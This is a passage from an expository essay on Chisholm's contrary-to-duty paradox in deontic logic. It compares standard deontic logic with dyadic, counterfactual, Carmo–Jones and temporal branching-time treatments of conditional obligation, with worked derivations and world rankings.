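# Chisholm's contrary-to-duty paradox and the limits of standard deontic logic

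## Chisholm's four sentences and why standard deontic logic cannot express them

Chisholm's paradox is a puzzle in deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies how claims about obligation, permission and prohibition follow from one another. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published it in 1963. It rests on four sentences about a man whose neighbours need help. Chisholm called him "a certain man", but later writers, including Saint-Croix and Thomason in *Chisholm's Paradox and Conditional Oughts*, call him Jones.

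1. It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if Jones goes, he tells the neighbours to expect him.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them to expect him.
4. He does not go.

The situation is ordinary. Telling the neighbours that help is coming is useful when it is true, but when it is false it may stop them from looking for help elsewhere. The four sentences seem consistent, since all could be true together, and independent, since none follows from the others. Yet standard deontic logic (SDL), the usual logic of "ought", cannot express them in a way that keeps them both consistent and independent. Hilpinen and McNamara (2013), in *Deontic Logic*, rate this as perhaps the most important puzzle in the field's twentieth-century history.

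Jones's primary obligation is to go, and he breaks it. His duty to keep quiet if he stays at home is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which concerns what ought to happen if someone violates a primary obligation. Such obligations are common in morality and law. For example, a person who has hurt a friend should apologise, and a borrower who misses the due date must pay a fine. Ostalé García (2014) points out in *Sellars y los imperativos contrarios al deber* that whether a conditional duty is contrary-to-duty depends on what other duties apply. "If Jones has taken the ladder, he ought to return it" is contrary-to-duty if he had no right to take it, but an ordinary borrower's duty if he had.

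### The logic in brief

SDL adds one symbol to ordinary propositional logic, which already has "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and the material conditional (→). The material conditional is a simplified "if": A → B is false when A is true and B is false, and true in every other case. So any conditional with a false first half is true, which causes much of the trouble below.

The added symbol is the operator O, where O(A) reads "it ought to be that A". Its standard interpretation, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. The ideal worlds are those in which everyone meets every obligation that actually holds. O(A) is true when A holds in all the ideal worlds, and SDL assumes that there is at least one ideal world. People break their duties, so the actual world need not be ideal, and O(A) does not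 imply A.

Two principles matter most here.

- **Distribution:** O(A → B) → (O(A) → O(B)). If "A → B" holds in every ideal world, and A does too, then B holds in every ideal world.
- **Axiom D:** ¬(O(A) ∧ O(¬A)). A and not-A are never both obligatory, because there is at least one ideal world and it cannot contain both.

SDL also counts every logical truth as obligatory. Together with distribution, this implies that whatever follows logically from something obligatory is also obligatory, and that obligations combine, so O(A) and O(B) together entail O(A ∧ B).

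### From von Wright to Chisholm

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright started the subject with an article in *Mind* in 1951. He modelled obligation on necessity and permission on possibility, in a system slightly weaker than SDL. He used O(A → B) to express that doing A commits a person to doing B.

Three years later Arthur Prior objected in a two-page note, also in *Mind*. In von Wright's system O(¬A) implies O(A → B) for any B. If theft is forbidden, then nobody steals in any ideal world, so "if he steals, he commits adultery" is true in every ideal world and therefore obligatory. On von Wright's reading, this means that stealing commits the thief to adultery. Hansen explains in *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* why this is not what people mean by commitment. If stealing did commit the thief to adultery, he would do a further wrong by staying faithful to his wife, just as he does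 by failing to make amends he is bound to make.

Prior suggested A → O(B), with the "ought" inside the conditional, and credited the idea to G. E. Hughes. This formula has a similar defect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Derived Obligation/Commitment (Prior 1954)* notes that if a person is not standing on his head, the formula implies that standing on his head commits him to giving away all his money. Von Wright gave up his earlier formula in 1956 and introduced a two-place operator for "B ought to be, given A".

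Chisholm's four-page article appeared in *Analysis* in December 1963. According to Ostalé García, he did not set out to present a paradox. He accepted Prior's argument against formalizing contrary-to-duty obligations as O(A → B), and he built the Jones example to rule out A → O(B) as well. He concluded that most recent deontic logics "cannot be applied to situations in which we wish to assert such imperatives."

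### The contradiction

Let g stand for "Jones goes to help his neighbours" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming". The translation closest to the English puts O where Chisholm put "ought", which is outside the conditional about giving notice, O(g → t), and inside the conditional about keeping quiet, ¬g → O¬t.

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(g) | premise: he ought to go |
| 2 | O(g → t) | premise: it ought to be that if he goes he tells |
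| 3 | ¬g → O(¬t) | premise: if he does not go he ought not to tell |
| 4 | ¬g | premise: he does not go |
| 5 | O(g) → O(t) | line 2, distribution |
| 6 | O(t) | lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(¬t) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | O(t) ∧ O(¬t) | lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | ¬(O(t) ∧ O(¬t)) | axiom D |

Lines 8 and 9 contradict each other. Jones goes in every ideal world, and so gives notice in every ideal world. But because he actually stays at home, line 3 requires that he gives no notice in any ideal world. No world satisfies both conditions, but SDL requires at least one ideal world.

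The two halves of the derivation use different patterns of inference, and most of the later debate is about these patterns. Deontic detachment, which yields O(t), is the inference from "A ought to be" and "B ought to be, given A" to "B ought to be". Factual detachment, which yields O(¬t), is the inference from "A is the case" and "B ought to be, given A" to "B ought to be". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, the translation O(A → B) supports only deontic detachment, and A → O(B) supports only factual detachment. Deriving the contradiction therefore requires one conditional of each form.

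### The other three translations

The mixed wording is therefore an obvious possible cause of the contradiction. It is not clear why Chisholm placed the two "oughts" differently, and Hilpinen and McNamara report that most writers treat the difference as a distraction. Making the two conditionals alike removes the contradiction, but it also makes one of the four sentences redundant.

Suppose we put the "ought" inside both conditionals, so that the duty to give notice becomes g → O(t). Because Jones does not go, g is false, and a material conditional with a false first half is true. The fact that Jones stays at home thus implies that if he goes he ought to tell. It equally implies that if he goes he ought *not* to tell, or ought to do anything else. The formula therefore fails to capture the original sentence, which made a substantive claim about giving notice.

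Now suppose the "ought" is outside both conditionals. The duty to keep quiet becomes O(¬g → ¬t), and Prior's objection applies. Jones goes in every ideal world, so ¬g is false and ¬g → ¬t is true in all of them. The duty to go therefore already implies O(¬g → ¬t). It also implies O(¬g → t), which on this reading means that if Jones stays at home he ought to announce that he is coming.

| "If he goes, he tells" | "If he does not go, he does not tell" | Result |
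|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | inconsistent |
| g → O(t) | ¬g → O(¬t) | ¬g implies g → O(t) |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | O(g) implies O(¬g → ¬t) |
| g → O(t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | both redundancies at once |

With one "ought" and one material conditional there are no other places to put the operator, so the list is complete.

The search fails because the operator O describes only ideal worlds, and Jones goes in all of those. The duty to keep quiet depends on which of the worlds where he does not go are better than others. In *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, Prakken and Sergot attribute the failure to SDL having only two grades of world, ideal and non-ideal, with no way to rank the non-ideal ones. Almost all deontic logicians now agree that a one-place "ought" and a material conditional cannot together express a contrary-to-duty obligation. They still disagree about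 whether the solution is a new "ought" operator or a better conditional.

### What a solution must deliver

A solution must at least keep Chisholm's four sentences consistent and independent. Loewer and Belzer (1983), in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment*, add that it should account for whatever plausibility each kind of detachment has, even though SDL cannot accommodate both without contradiction. This seems fair, because each is hard to give up. If Jones ought to go, and ought to give notice if he goes, then "I wasn't going to go anyway" is a poor excuse for not having given notice, which supports deontic detachment. But a rule about what to do after a breach is of little use if the breach never brings it into force, which supports factual detachment. Someone who has broken a promise wants to know whether she ought to apologise, and "you ought to, given that you broke it" should let her conclude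 that she ought to.

A solution must also preserve the fact that someone violated a duty. If Jones stays at home and keeps quiet, he meets the contrary-to-duty obligation but has still failed his neighbours. Prakken and Sergot raise this objection to systems in which the contrary-to-duty obligation defeats the original duty, as an exception defeats a rule. Treating the obligation as an exception implies that Jones did nothing wrong by staying at home, but the obligation applies only if he violated a duty.

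The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a longer list of nine requirements from the logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones. One requires the two conditionals to have the same logical form, which by itself excludes the mixed translation. Another requires that the form given to one sentence not depend on the form given to the rest. These are more open to dispute than the four above, but they rule out choosing each formula just to avoid the contradiction.

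### Giving up axiom D

The contradiction depends on axiom D, so the quickest repair is to drop that axiom. There are independent reasons to doubt it. A person who promises one friend that she will attend a meeting and another that she will stay away seems to have conflicting obligations, but SDL treats the description of her predicament as a contradiction. However, McNamara and Prakken write in *Introduction* that they know of nobody who has proposed accepting conflicting obligations to resolve Chisholm's paradox, and there are good reasons for this reluctance.

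Dropping axiom D does not remove the conflict. Lines 1 to 8 of the derivation still stand, so Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming and also ought not to tell them. Nothing in the story suggests such a dilemma, since he made no rival promises. He is staying at home and, given that, should not tell them he is coming.

Worse, the conflict makes every proposition obligatory. Obligations combine in SDL, so O(t) and O(¬t) give O(t ∧ ¬t). Every proposition follows from a contradiction, and whatever follows from something obligatory is obligatory, so O(r) holds for any r. For example, Jones ought to burn down the barn, and he also ought not to. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) explains this in terms of worlds. If A and ¬A are both obligatory, there are no ideal worlds. Every proposition is then true in all ideal worlds, since there are none to provide a counterexample.

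Letting obligations combine only when they can be met together blocks the step from O(t) and O(¬t) to O(t ∧ ¬t), but it does little to contain the damage. Take any r that is compatible with ¬t. Since t entails t ∨ r, O(t) entails O(t ∨ r). Because t ∨ r and ¬t can be true together, the restricted rule then allows O((t ∨ r) ∧ ¬t), which entails O(r). If r is compatible only with t, the same argument works with t and ¬t exchanged. A single conflict therefore makes everything that is not logically impossible obligatory, which Hilpinen and McNamara find no more acceptable than the original outcome. A logic that tolerates genuine dilemmas needs deeper changes than the removal of one axiom.

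Dropping axiom D also does not solve a problem that Prakken and Sergot named the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a promise to help a friend. You ought to keep the promise (k). It ought to be that if you keep it, you do not apologise. If you do not keep it, you ought to apologise (a). You do not keep it. Factual detachment gives O(a), which combines with the primary obligation O(k) to give O(k ∧ a), so you ought to keep your promise and apologise for not keeping it.

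A person could do both, so the conclusion is consistent. But nobody who accepts the four sentences would accept it, because it implies that in the ideal worlds people keep their promises and then apologise for breaking them. The derivation uses neither axiom D nor the clause about not apologising if you keep your word, so the same problem arises in the consistent translation where both conditionals have the "ought" inside.

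The paradox can arise without a conditional. Saint-Croix and Thomason give a version in which Jones ought to assist his neighbours, but he will not, so he ought to tell them that he will not. Together, these obligations imply that Jones ought both to assist them and to tell them that he will not. The premises are plausible, but this conclusion is plainly false. They conclude that a better account of "if" cannot fully resolve the paradox, because what Jones ought to do changes once we take it as given that he will stay at home.

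## Treating "ought, given that" as a single two-place operator

Von Wright's two-place operator, O(B/A), reads "it ought to be that B, given A", and is a basic symbol in the system he published in 1964. Van Fraassen (1972) explains that von Wright thought conditional obligation could not be defined in terms of unconditional obligation, but that the reverse was possible. O(A) is short for O(A/⊤), where ⊤ is any logical truth and so adds no real condition. Within a few years this had become one of the two main approaches, and von Wright (1967), in *Deontic Logics*, sorted the existing systems into monadic (one-place) and dyadic (two-place).

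A new symbol avoids the contradiction only if it has a suitable meaning. The Swedish philosopher Bengt Hansson proposed such a meaning in 1969, and the American philosopher David Lewis developed it in a 1974 paper, reprinted in *Papers in ethics and social philosophy* (2000). Lewis uses the example of a robbery. It ought not to be that you are robbed, so it also ought not to be that you are robbed and then helped. But given that you have been robbed, you ought to be helped. The robbery rules out the best possibilities, and in the best of those that remain, you are helped.

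### Ranking the worlds

SDL divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, while Hansson and Lewis rank them from better to worse. O(B/A) is true when, among the worlds where A is true, B is true in all the best ones. O(B) is true when B is true in all the best worlds overall, as in SDL.

This definition assumes that there are best A-worlds, which fails if the A-worlds get better and better without end. Lewis therefore uses a more general condition: O(B/A) is true when some world with both A and B ranks above every world with A and not-B. With a finite number of worlds, the two versions differ only when A is impossible, in which case Lewis counts O(B/A) as false and Hansson counts it as true. Lewis regards this choice as a matter of convenience. Spohn (1975), in *An analysis of Hansson's dyadic deontic logic*, gave a complete set of axioms for Hansson's main system and showed that a mechanical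 procedure can decide which of its formulas are valid.

Chisholm's story needs only four worlds. The ranking below follows the model in Parent (2021), *Preference Semantics for Hansson-type Dyadic Deontic Logic*.

| World | Does Jones go? | Does he tell? | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | best |
| w2 | yes | no | second |
| w3 | no | no | third |
| w4 | no | yes | worst |

Suppose the actual world is w3, where Jones stays at home and keeps quiet.

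1. O(g) is true, because Jones goes in w1, the best world.
2. O(t/g) is true, because the best world where he goes is w1, and there he tells.
3. O(¬t/¬g) is true, because the best world where he does not go is w3, and there he does not tell.
4. ¬g is true in w3.

So the four sentences are consistent. (Swapping w2 and w3 in the ranking would change nothing.) To show they are also independent, we need four more cases, each making one sentence false and the other three true.

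| Ranking, best first | Actual world | The only false sentence |
|---|---|---|
| w3, w1, w2, w4 | w3 | 1: he ought to go |
| w2, w1, w3, w4 | w3 | 2: given that he goes, he ought to tell |
| w1, w2, w4, w3 | w3 | 3: given that he does not go, he ought not to tell |
| w1, w2, w3, w4 | w1 | 4: he does not go |

In SDL, the duty to go already implies O(¬g → ¬t). With the two-place operator, that duty places a world where Jones goes at the top but leaves the order of w3 and w4 open, so sentence 3 adds information. The two conditional duties also have the same form, and the breach can still be represented, since O(g) is true and g is false in w3.

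### Which inferences survive

Deontic detachment, the inference from O(A) and O(B/A) to O(B), is valid on this account. If O(A) is true, all the best worlds are A-worlds, so they are also the best A-worlds. If O(B/A) is also true, B holds in all the best A-worlds. B therefore holds in all the best worlds, which is what O(B) means. In Jones's case, O(g) and O(t/g) entail O(t).

The four-world model is a counterexample to factual detachment. In w3 both ¬g and O(¬t/¬g) are true, but O(¬t) is false because Jones tells in w1. It is also a counterexample to strengthening the antecedent, the inference from O(B/A) to O(B/A ∧ C). In the model, O(t), which is short for O(t/⊤), is true, but O(t/¬g) is false.

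Parent points out that the solution works only because factual detachment and strengthening the antecedent both fail. The first would yield O(¬t) alongside O(t), and the second would yield O(t/¬g) alongside O(¬t/¬g). DeCew (1978), in *The Problem of Conditional Obligation*, uses a loan to illustrate an independent reason to reject strengthening the antecedent. Smith ought to repay fifty dollars given that he has borrowed it, but not given that he has borrowed it and the lender has forgiven the debt.

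Without any strengthening, the logic can lose duties that should still hold. Presumably Jones ought not to burn down the barn, whether or not he visits his neighbours. But in the ranking, the best world of all can be one where he leaves the barn alone, while the best world where he stays at home is one where he burns it down, because nothing in the logic carries the unrelated duty over. Prakken and Sergot make this point about a rule that a killer should first offer the victim a cigarette. If offering cigarettes is also forbidden, whoever writes the rule for killers should take account of that. They tried to add conditions that would make the lower-ranked worlds resemble the higher ones, and concluded that the standard ways of constructing models could not supply them.

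### The duty Jones now has

The main objection is that the logic does not allow factual detachment. Jones is not going, yet the logic implies that he ought to tell his neighbours he is coming. No rule leads from the premise O(¬t/¬g) and the fact ¬g to O(¬t), which is the advice he needs.

Defenders can reply that O(t) is correct, since planning to stay at home is no excuse. This reply is persuasive while Jones can still go. Even then, Loewer and Belzer doubt that O(g) expresses the first sentence. "Jones ought to go" is about his duty in this world, where he and others have already done many things wrong, and what happens in a perfect world may have little bearing on that duty. They suggest that O(B/A) expresses a prima facie duty, which further facts can defeat, and that the logic has no formula for the duties people actually have.

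Prakken and Sergot disagree with the prima facie reading because staying at home violates the duty to go and does not defeat it. They treat A as a context, the facts an agent takes for granted in deciding what to do. A moral code can include advice for a context without approving of it, so it can forbid killing and still require killers to kill gently. This seems a better account of O(¬t/¬g), but it leaves open when Jones may take his absence for granted and act on the result.

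The Swedish logician Lennart Åqvist called this the dilemma on commitment and detachment. *A Deontic Logic Framework Allowing for Factual Detachment* (Straßer 2009) quotes his remark that "we seem to feel that detachment should be possible after all." But unrestricted detachment brings back the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a linguistic worry about the dyadic view. "If he does not go, he ought not to tell" looks like a combination of "if" and "ought", but the dyadic view treats it as an idiom whose meaning does not come from those parts.

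A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can avoid it any longer. If Jones can no longer go, w1 and w2 are ruled out, and w3 is the best world left.

### Keeping factual detachment instead

Other logicians instead kept factual detachment, gave up deontic detachment, and looked for a better way to formalize "if". Mott's *On Chisholm's Paradox* (1973) uses a version of the paradox in which Jones robs Smith. Jones ought not to rob Smith; it ought to be that if Jones does not rob him, Jones is not punished; and if Jones does rob him, Jones ought to be punished.

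Mott first tried a strict conditional, which requires that in every possible case where Jones has not robbed Smith, he ought not to be punished. This is too strong, because Jones might have murdered Smith instead. Mott therefore turned to the counterfactual conditional that Lewis was developing. "If A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the A-worlds (worlds where A is true) most similar to the actual one. Although Jones could possibly murder Smith, we may assume he does not do so in the most similar worlds where he does not rob him.

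In Chisholm's example, the conditional duties become "if Jones went, it would be that he ought to tell" and "if he did not go, it would be that he ought not to tell". Jones does not go, so the most similar world where he does not go is the actual one, and O(¬t) follows. O(t) does not follow, because his duty to go does not imply that he goes. Unlike the corresponding material conditional, the first conditional is not trivially true, because it depends on what Jones's duties would be if he went.

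Mott also argued against judging duties by perfect worlds. In the best logically possible world nobody is hungry, perhaps because manna has fallen from the sky, so Jones has no need to put a pound in the Oxfam box. By that standard he has no duty to give, and duties that involve sacrifice tend to disappear. Mott concluded that what we ought to do depends on the best world we can "get to" from this one.

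Mott's approach has two difficulties besides the loss of deontic detachment. Chisholm's second sentence begins "It ought to be that", and James Tomberlin argued in 1981 that its "ought" should therefore govern the whole conditional. But then the contradiction returns, because in every ideal world Jones goes and would tell if he went, so he tells in all of them, which gives O(t) again. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this argument inconclusive, because placing the "ought" inside the conditional is also a reasonable reading. The approach still leads to the pragmatic oddity as well, because O(g) and O(¬t) combine into O(g ∧ ¬t), so Jones ought to go without telling anyone.

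Azizah al-Hibri's 1978 system keeps the two-place operator but changes its meaning. O(B/A) is true when B holds in all the worlds that are "best achievable" from the actual world with respect to A. Factual detachment is an axiom, and deontic detachment is invalid. Loewer and Belzer show that all her axioms hold if we define O(B/A) as the counterfactual "if A were true, it would be that B ought to be", so her view is close to Mott's. Their main objection is that she must deny that Jones ever had a duty to tell in a case like his. It seems more natural to say that he had one and lost it when it became certain that he would not go.

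DeCew's objection, from a 1981 article that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, is about the period before that. Suppose that I will break a promise, and that if I break it I ought to apologise. It does not follow that I ought to apologise now. While I can still keep the promise, I ought to keep it, and then I will have nothing to apologise for. A duty I can still meet should not give way to its replacement just because I will not meet it. DeCew had earlier discussed a similar example from Patricia Greenspan, about a driver who will get a parking ticket next month. If she gets a ticket she ought to pay the fine, but today her duty may be to avoid both the ticket and the fine.

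The gentle murder case makes the problem worse. If Doe will kill his mother, and ought to kill her gently if he kills her, factual detachment implies that he ought to kill her gently, although he could refrain from killing her. One reply, which Straßer takes from a logician named Wang, is that the conclusion sounds monstrous only if we forget the premise that he will kill her. Straßer thinks both sides have a point because they have different oughts in mind. Doe has an instrumental obligation to kill gently, since that is the best course left once we set aside the duties already violated, but he also has a proper obligation not to kill, which still binds him when he violates it.

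### Carmo and Jones: ideal and actual oughts

Carmo and Jones had already built a logic with two such oughts, which they first proposed in 1997 and whose best-known version appeared in 2002. In their system, O(B/A) means that B is obligatory, if possible, in any context where A is fixed. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguish two senses of "fixed". A fact may be fixed given what the people involved have decided to do, or fixed whatever they decide. Each sense has its own version of factual detachment. O(B/A) yields an actual obligation that B if A is fixed in the first sense, and an ideal one if A is fixed in the second. Both versions also require that B and not-B each still be possible in the corresponding sense.

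Suppose Jones has firmly decided to stay at home but could change his mind, and has not yet told his neighbours anything. His absence is fixed given his decision, so he has an actual obligation not to tell. But it is not fixed regardless of what he decides, so his ideal obligation is still to go and to tell. These obligations do not contradict each other because they involve different operators. The pragmatic oddity does not arise either, because going is impossible given his decision, so he has no actual obligation to go that could combine with his actual obligation not to tell. *Models of the Chisholm set* notes that for Carmo and Jones, factual detachment leads to actual duties and deontic detachment to ideal ones.

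Carmo and Jones's system meets all nine of their requirements, but it is unclear which ought should guide the Jones of Chisholm's example. He cannot obey both, since one requires him to tell and the other requires him not to. If neither should guide him, the logic gives no practical guidance. If only the ideal ought should, the actual one seems to have little point. If the actual ought should, the encyclopedia's objection is serious. Jones has an actual duty to keep quiet, and no actual duty to go, merely because he has decided not to go. Deciding to break a promise should not cancel the duty to keep it, or duties would be very easy to get rid of. Carmo and Jones could reply that the ideal duty remains and that he is violating it. But they would then be conceding that the "actual" ought is narrower than its name suggests and covers only what he should do if he sticks to his decision.

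### Two results about Carmo and Jones's axioms

A different problem concerns the axioms, which Carmo and Jones have revised several times, most recently in 2022. In *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*, Kjos-Hanssen (2026) derives an absurd conclusion from three axioms of the 2022 revision. Suppose a student, James, is taking an exam graded A, B, C, D or F. Suppose also that given an A or a B, his grade ought to be an A, and that given a C or a D, it ought to be a C.

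1. One axiom, 5(b), makes obligations in a context depend only on the possibilities in that context. If the grade is A or B, then "A or C" amounts to "A". So given an A or a B, the grade ought to be A or C.
2. By the same axiom, given a C or a D, it ought to be A or C.
3. Under axiom 5(f), what is obligatory in two contexts is obligatory in the context that covers both. So given an A, B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
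4. Under axiom 5(e), an obligation persists in any narrower context where meeting it is still possible. So given a B, C or D, the grade ought to be A or C.
5. An A is no longer available, so by 5(b) again, given a B, C or D, the grade ought to be a C.

In Kjos-Hanssen's argument, James cannot get an A, and it follows that he ought to get a C even though he could get a B. Kjos-Hanssen found the argument by studying the output of a computer-algebra script from his 1996 term paper on Chisholm's sentences.

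A Hansson–Lewis ranking would block the argument at step 4. If the grades rank in their usual order, the best case among A, B, C and D is an A, so "A or C" is true there. Without the A, the best case is a B, and "A or C" is false. Axiom 5(e) is a limited form of strengthening the antecedent. It carries unrelated duties, such as the duty not to burn down the barn, into the context of a violation, which the plain ranking could not do, but it also carries over duties that it should not.

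The second result concerns the strongest version of the 1997 system, which consists of axioms 5(a) to 5(e). The axioms other than 5(c) imply that if something is obligatory in a context and does not happen, everything still possible becomes obligatory. If Jones ought to go, then given that he stays at home, he ought to tell and also ought not to tell. The strong form of 5(c) combines even incompatible obligations, so Jones would be obliged to do the impossible, which 5(a) rules out.

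Kjos-Hanssen proves that with a finite number of worlds this system has only three kinds of model. In the first, there are no obligations. In the second, the only obligatory propositions are those already true throughout the context, so there is nothing to avoid. In the third, the only real duty is to avoid a single forbidden world. None of these fits Chisholm's story. If Jones ought to go, he must avoid at least two worlds, one where he stays home and tells and one where he stays home and keeps quiet. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, has verified both results.

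Carmo and Jones have since weakened 5(c), but it is not known whether the weaker system has an equally simple classification. Weakening 5(c) does not help with the exam, because that argument never uses it. Dropping 5(e) allows more promising models. Kjos-Hanssen starts with a duty and a second duty that applies when the first is violated, and finds the smallest model that satisfies both along with axioms 5(b), 5(d) and 5(f). In that model, whatever holds in all the best remaining worlds is obligatory, so the model is in effect a Hansson–Lewis ranking with three grades of world.

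## Letting obligations change with time, and the cases where time does not help

The logics so far leave out time, but people gain and lose obligations as time passes. Loewer and Belzer give the example of their own paper, which they were obliged to finish by 1 August 1981. That obligation ended when the editor extended the deadline. Jones's obligations might change too. If at one time he ought to tell his neighbours, and at a later time he ought not to, both halves of the SDL derivation can be right without contradicting each other. Richmond Thomason proposed a solution of this kind in 1981. Van Eck (1982), Loewer and Belzer (1983) and Daniel Rönnedal (2018) later combined time with a two-place "ought".

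### Branching histories

These logics represent time as a tree. Each path through the tree is a history, a possible complete course of events, and two histories are identical until they diverge. The histories open at a given time are those with the same past as the actual one. A fact is settled at that time if it holds in all of them. A settled fact stays settled, because a history that is no longer open never becomes open again.

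Loewer and Belzer rank histories from better to worse. Under their rule, A ought to be the case at a given time if A holds in all the best histories still open at that time. Some ideal histories are open at the start, but events and people's choices may later rule them out. The duty is then to bring about one of the best histories that remain.

In their version of Chisholm's story, Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother. It ought to be that if she buys it, she calls to say she is coming. If she does not buy it, she ought not to call. She does not buy it. Let time 1 be just before her last chance to buy the ticket runs out, and time 2 just after. She can still call after time 2. The table gives one ranking that fits the story.

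| Rank | Does she buy? | Does she call? | Open at time 1? | Open at time 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | yes | yes | yes | no |
| second | no | no | yes | yes |
| third | yes | no | yes | no |
| worst | no | yes | yes | yes |

At time 1 the best open history is the one where she buys the ticket and calls, so she ought to do both, as deontic detachment predicts. At time 2 she has no ticket, and in the best remaining history she does not call, so she ought not to call, as factual detachment predicts. Both inferences succeed, and their conclusions are compatible because they concern her duties at different times. The pragmatic oddity does not arise either, since at time 2 she has a duty not to call but no duty to buy the ticket. The account still represents her breach, because at time 1 she ought to buy the ticket and does not.

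One strange consequence of the rule is that every settled fact ought to be, because it holds in every open history and therefore in the best ones. Loewer and Belzer discuss a disturbing example from Paul Ziff. It is now settled that Hitler murdered millions of Jews, so under the rule it now ought to be that he did. They reply that this does not imply that it ought to have been so in the 1930s. Following Thomason, they separate deliberation about what to do next from judgment of what people have done. For judgment they add an operator that is evaluated over the histories open at an earlier time. This answer seems good enough, provided we use the ordinary operator only for choices that are still open.

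Rönnedal's system gives similar results for a promise, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Suppose you promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you will see her again on Saturday. On Monday, it is true that you ought not to apologise on Saturday, because you can still keep the promise. Once you have broken it on Friday, you ought to apologise on Saturday. This answers DeCew's worry that factual detachment creates a duty to apologise too early. Deriving the duty to apologise requires assuming that the conditional duty is still in force on Friday, which seems harmless here.

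Thomason hoped that time would make a special conditional "ought" unnecessary. Loewer and Belzer disagree. A one-place "ought" with dates can record that Arabella's duty changes from calling to not calling, but it cannot explain the change. The ranking explains it because it already specifies what is best if she buys the ticket and what is best if she does not.

The ranking of histories must also preserve duties unrelated to the breach. Prakken and Sergot imagine someone who ought to attend a neighbour's party and later ought to pay taxes. If he misses the party, a completely different set of histories becomes the best available. He should still pay his taxes in all of them, but, as in the undated example of Jones and the barn, nothing in the tree guarantees that he does.

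### Why a settled condition is not enough

In the Riggs case, a court ruled that a murderer ought not to inherit from the grandfather he had killed. The will was valid, and given a valid will, the heir ought to inherit, but the murder was also a settled fact. So a conditional duty and a settled condition do not always yield an actual duty, because another settled fact may matter too.

Loewer and Belzer therefore add a premise. A is ethically sufficient for B if, whenever A is settled and B is still undecided, no other difference between histories affects whether B is obligatory, forbidden or neither. The valid will was not ethically sufficient for the inheritance. Their rule for factual detachment has four premises:

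1. It ought to be that B, given A.
2. A is ethically sufficient for B.
3. A is settled at the time in question.
4. B is still possible at that time.

It follows that, at that time, it ought to be that B. For deontic detachment, the third premise becomes "at that time, it ought to be that A". Sufficiency matters here too, because O(B/A) concerns the best of *all* the histories where A is true, and those best histories may no longer be possible.

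If A described everything settled at a time, the extra premise would be unnecessary. Nobody knows everything that is settled, but most of it is irrelevant. Whether George Washington chopped down the cherry tree, for example, has no bearing on what Arabella should do today. The premise states an assumption that people usually leave implicit, and that assumption is a value judgment. Loewer and Belzer use this point against John Searle's attempt to derive an "ought" from the fact that someone has made a promise. The promise creates an actual duty only if nothing else outweighs it, and whether anything does is not purely a question of fact.

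They also think the premise explains why people hesitate over Chisholm's story. Chisholm does not say if anything besides Jones's staying at home affects whether he should tell his neighbours. Readers may also lose track of which time an "ought" is about.

### Jones tells before he goes

Arabella fails to buy the ticket before she has to decide whether to call. Jones decides in the opposite order, first whether to tell his neighbours he is coming (time 1) and then whether to go (time 2). At time 1 he can still go, so the best open history is the one where he tells them and goes. On the temporal view he therefore ought to tell them, even if he will in fact stay at home. By the time his absence is settled, he has either told them or not, so the duty not to tell them arises too late to guide him. It can guide him only if his absence is settled before he decides whether to tell them, for example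 if he misses the last train but could still phone.

The familiar argument for this verdict is that a choice Jones has not yet made should not cancel a duty he has now. Loewer and Belzer make a similar point about Arabella. Suppose she could call but is not going to. In the ranking above, if she does not call, it is better that she does not buy the ticket. But it does not follow that she now ought not to buy it. She ought to buy it and call. Won (2021), in *Chisholm's Paradox Revisited*, finds it "deeply unsatisfactory" that theories based on a ranking imply that Jones ought to tell when he does not go. Yet Won accepts that Jones ought to tell while he can still catch a train and help.

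The objection to this advice is that following it may do harm. If Jones tells his neighbours he is coming and then stays at home, he brings about the worst history, in which they wait for help that never arrives. A friend who knew he would not go would advise him not to tell them he was coming.

The temporal verdict seems right as part of a plan, since Jones ought to go *and* tell. But in these logics, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory, so "he ought to tell" follows by itself, even though telling without going is worse than doing neither. The friend's advice is also reasonable, but it takes for granted something that Jones can still change. An account that considers only what is settled cannot accommodate that kind of advice.

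### When the breach and the duty coincide

Doe's case, a version of James Forrester's gentle murder paradox (1984), has no gap in time. Given that Doe kills, SDL with an ordinary "if" implies that he ought to kill gently. Killing gently entails killing, so he ought to kill, which contradicts his duty not to.

Attaching dates to obligations does not help in the gentle murder case, because the murderer kills and kills gently in the same act. Before the act he can still refrain from killing, and after it both the killing and its manner are settled, so there is no time when the killing is settled but its gentleness is still open.

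One could block the contradiction by denying that whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory. This principle is doubtful on other grounds, since it implies that someone who ought to mail a letter ought to mail it or burn it. But Prakken and Sergot reply that some form of the principle must survive, because someone told not to kill must be able to infer that she ought not to kill by strangling.

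Their own example comes from the regulations for a holiday cottage. There must be no dog. If there is no dog, there must be no warning sign. If there is a dog, there must be a warning sign. There is a dog. Let d stand for "there is a dog" and w for "there is a warning sign". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that these rules are inconsistent in temporal dyadic systems like Rönnedal's. The proof runs, in outline:

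| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(¬d) | premise |
| 2 | O(¬w/¬d) | premise |
| 3 | O(w/d) | premise |
| 4 | d | premise |
| 5 | O(¬w) | lines 1 and 2, deontic detachment |
| 6 | O(w) | lines 3 and 4, factual detachment |
| 7 | contradiction | lines 5 and 6 |

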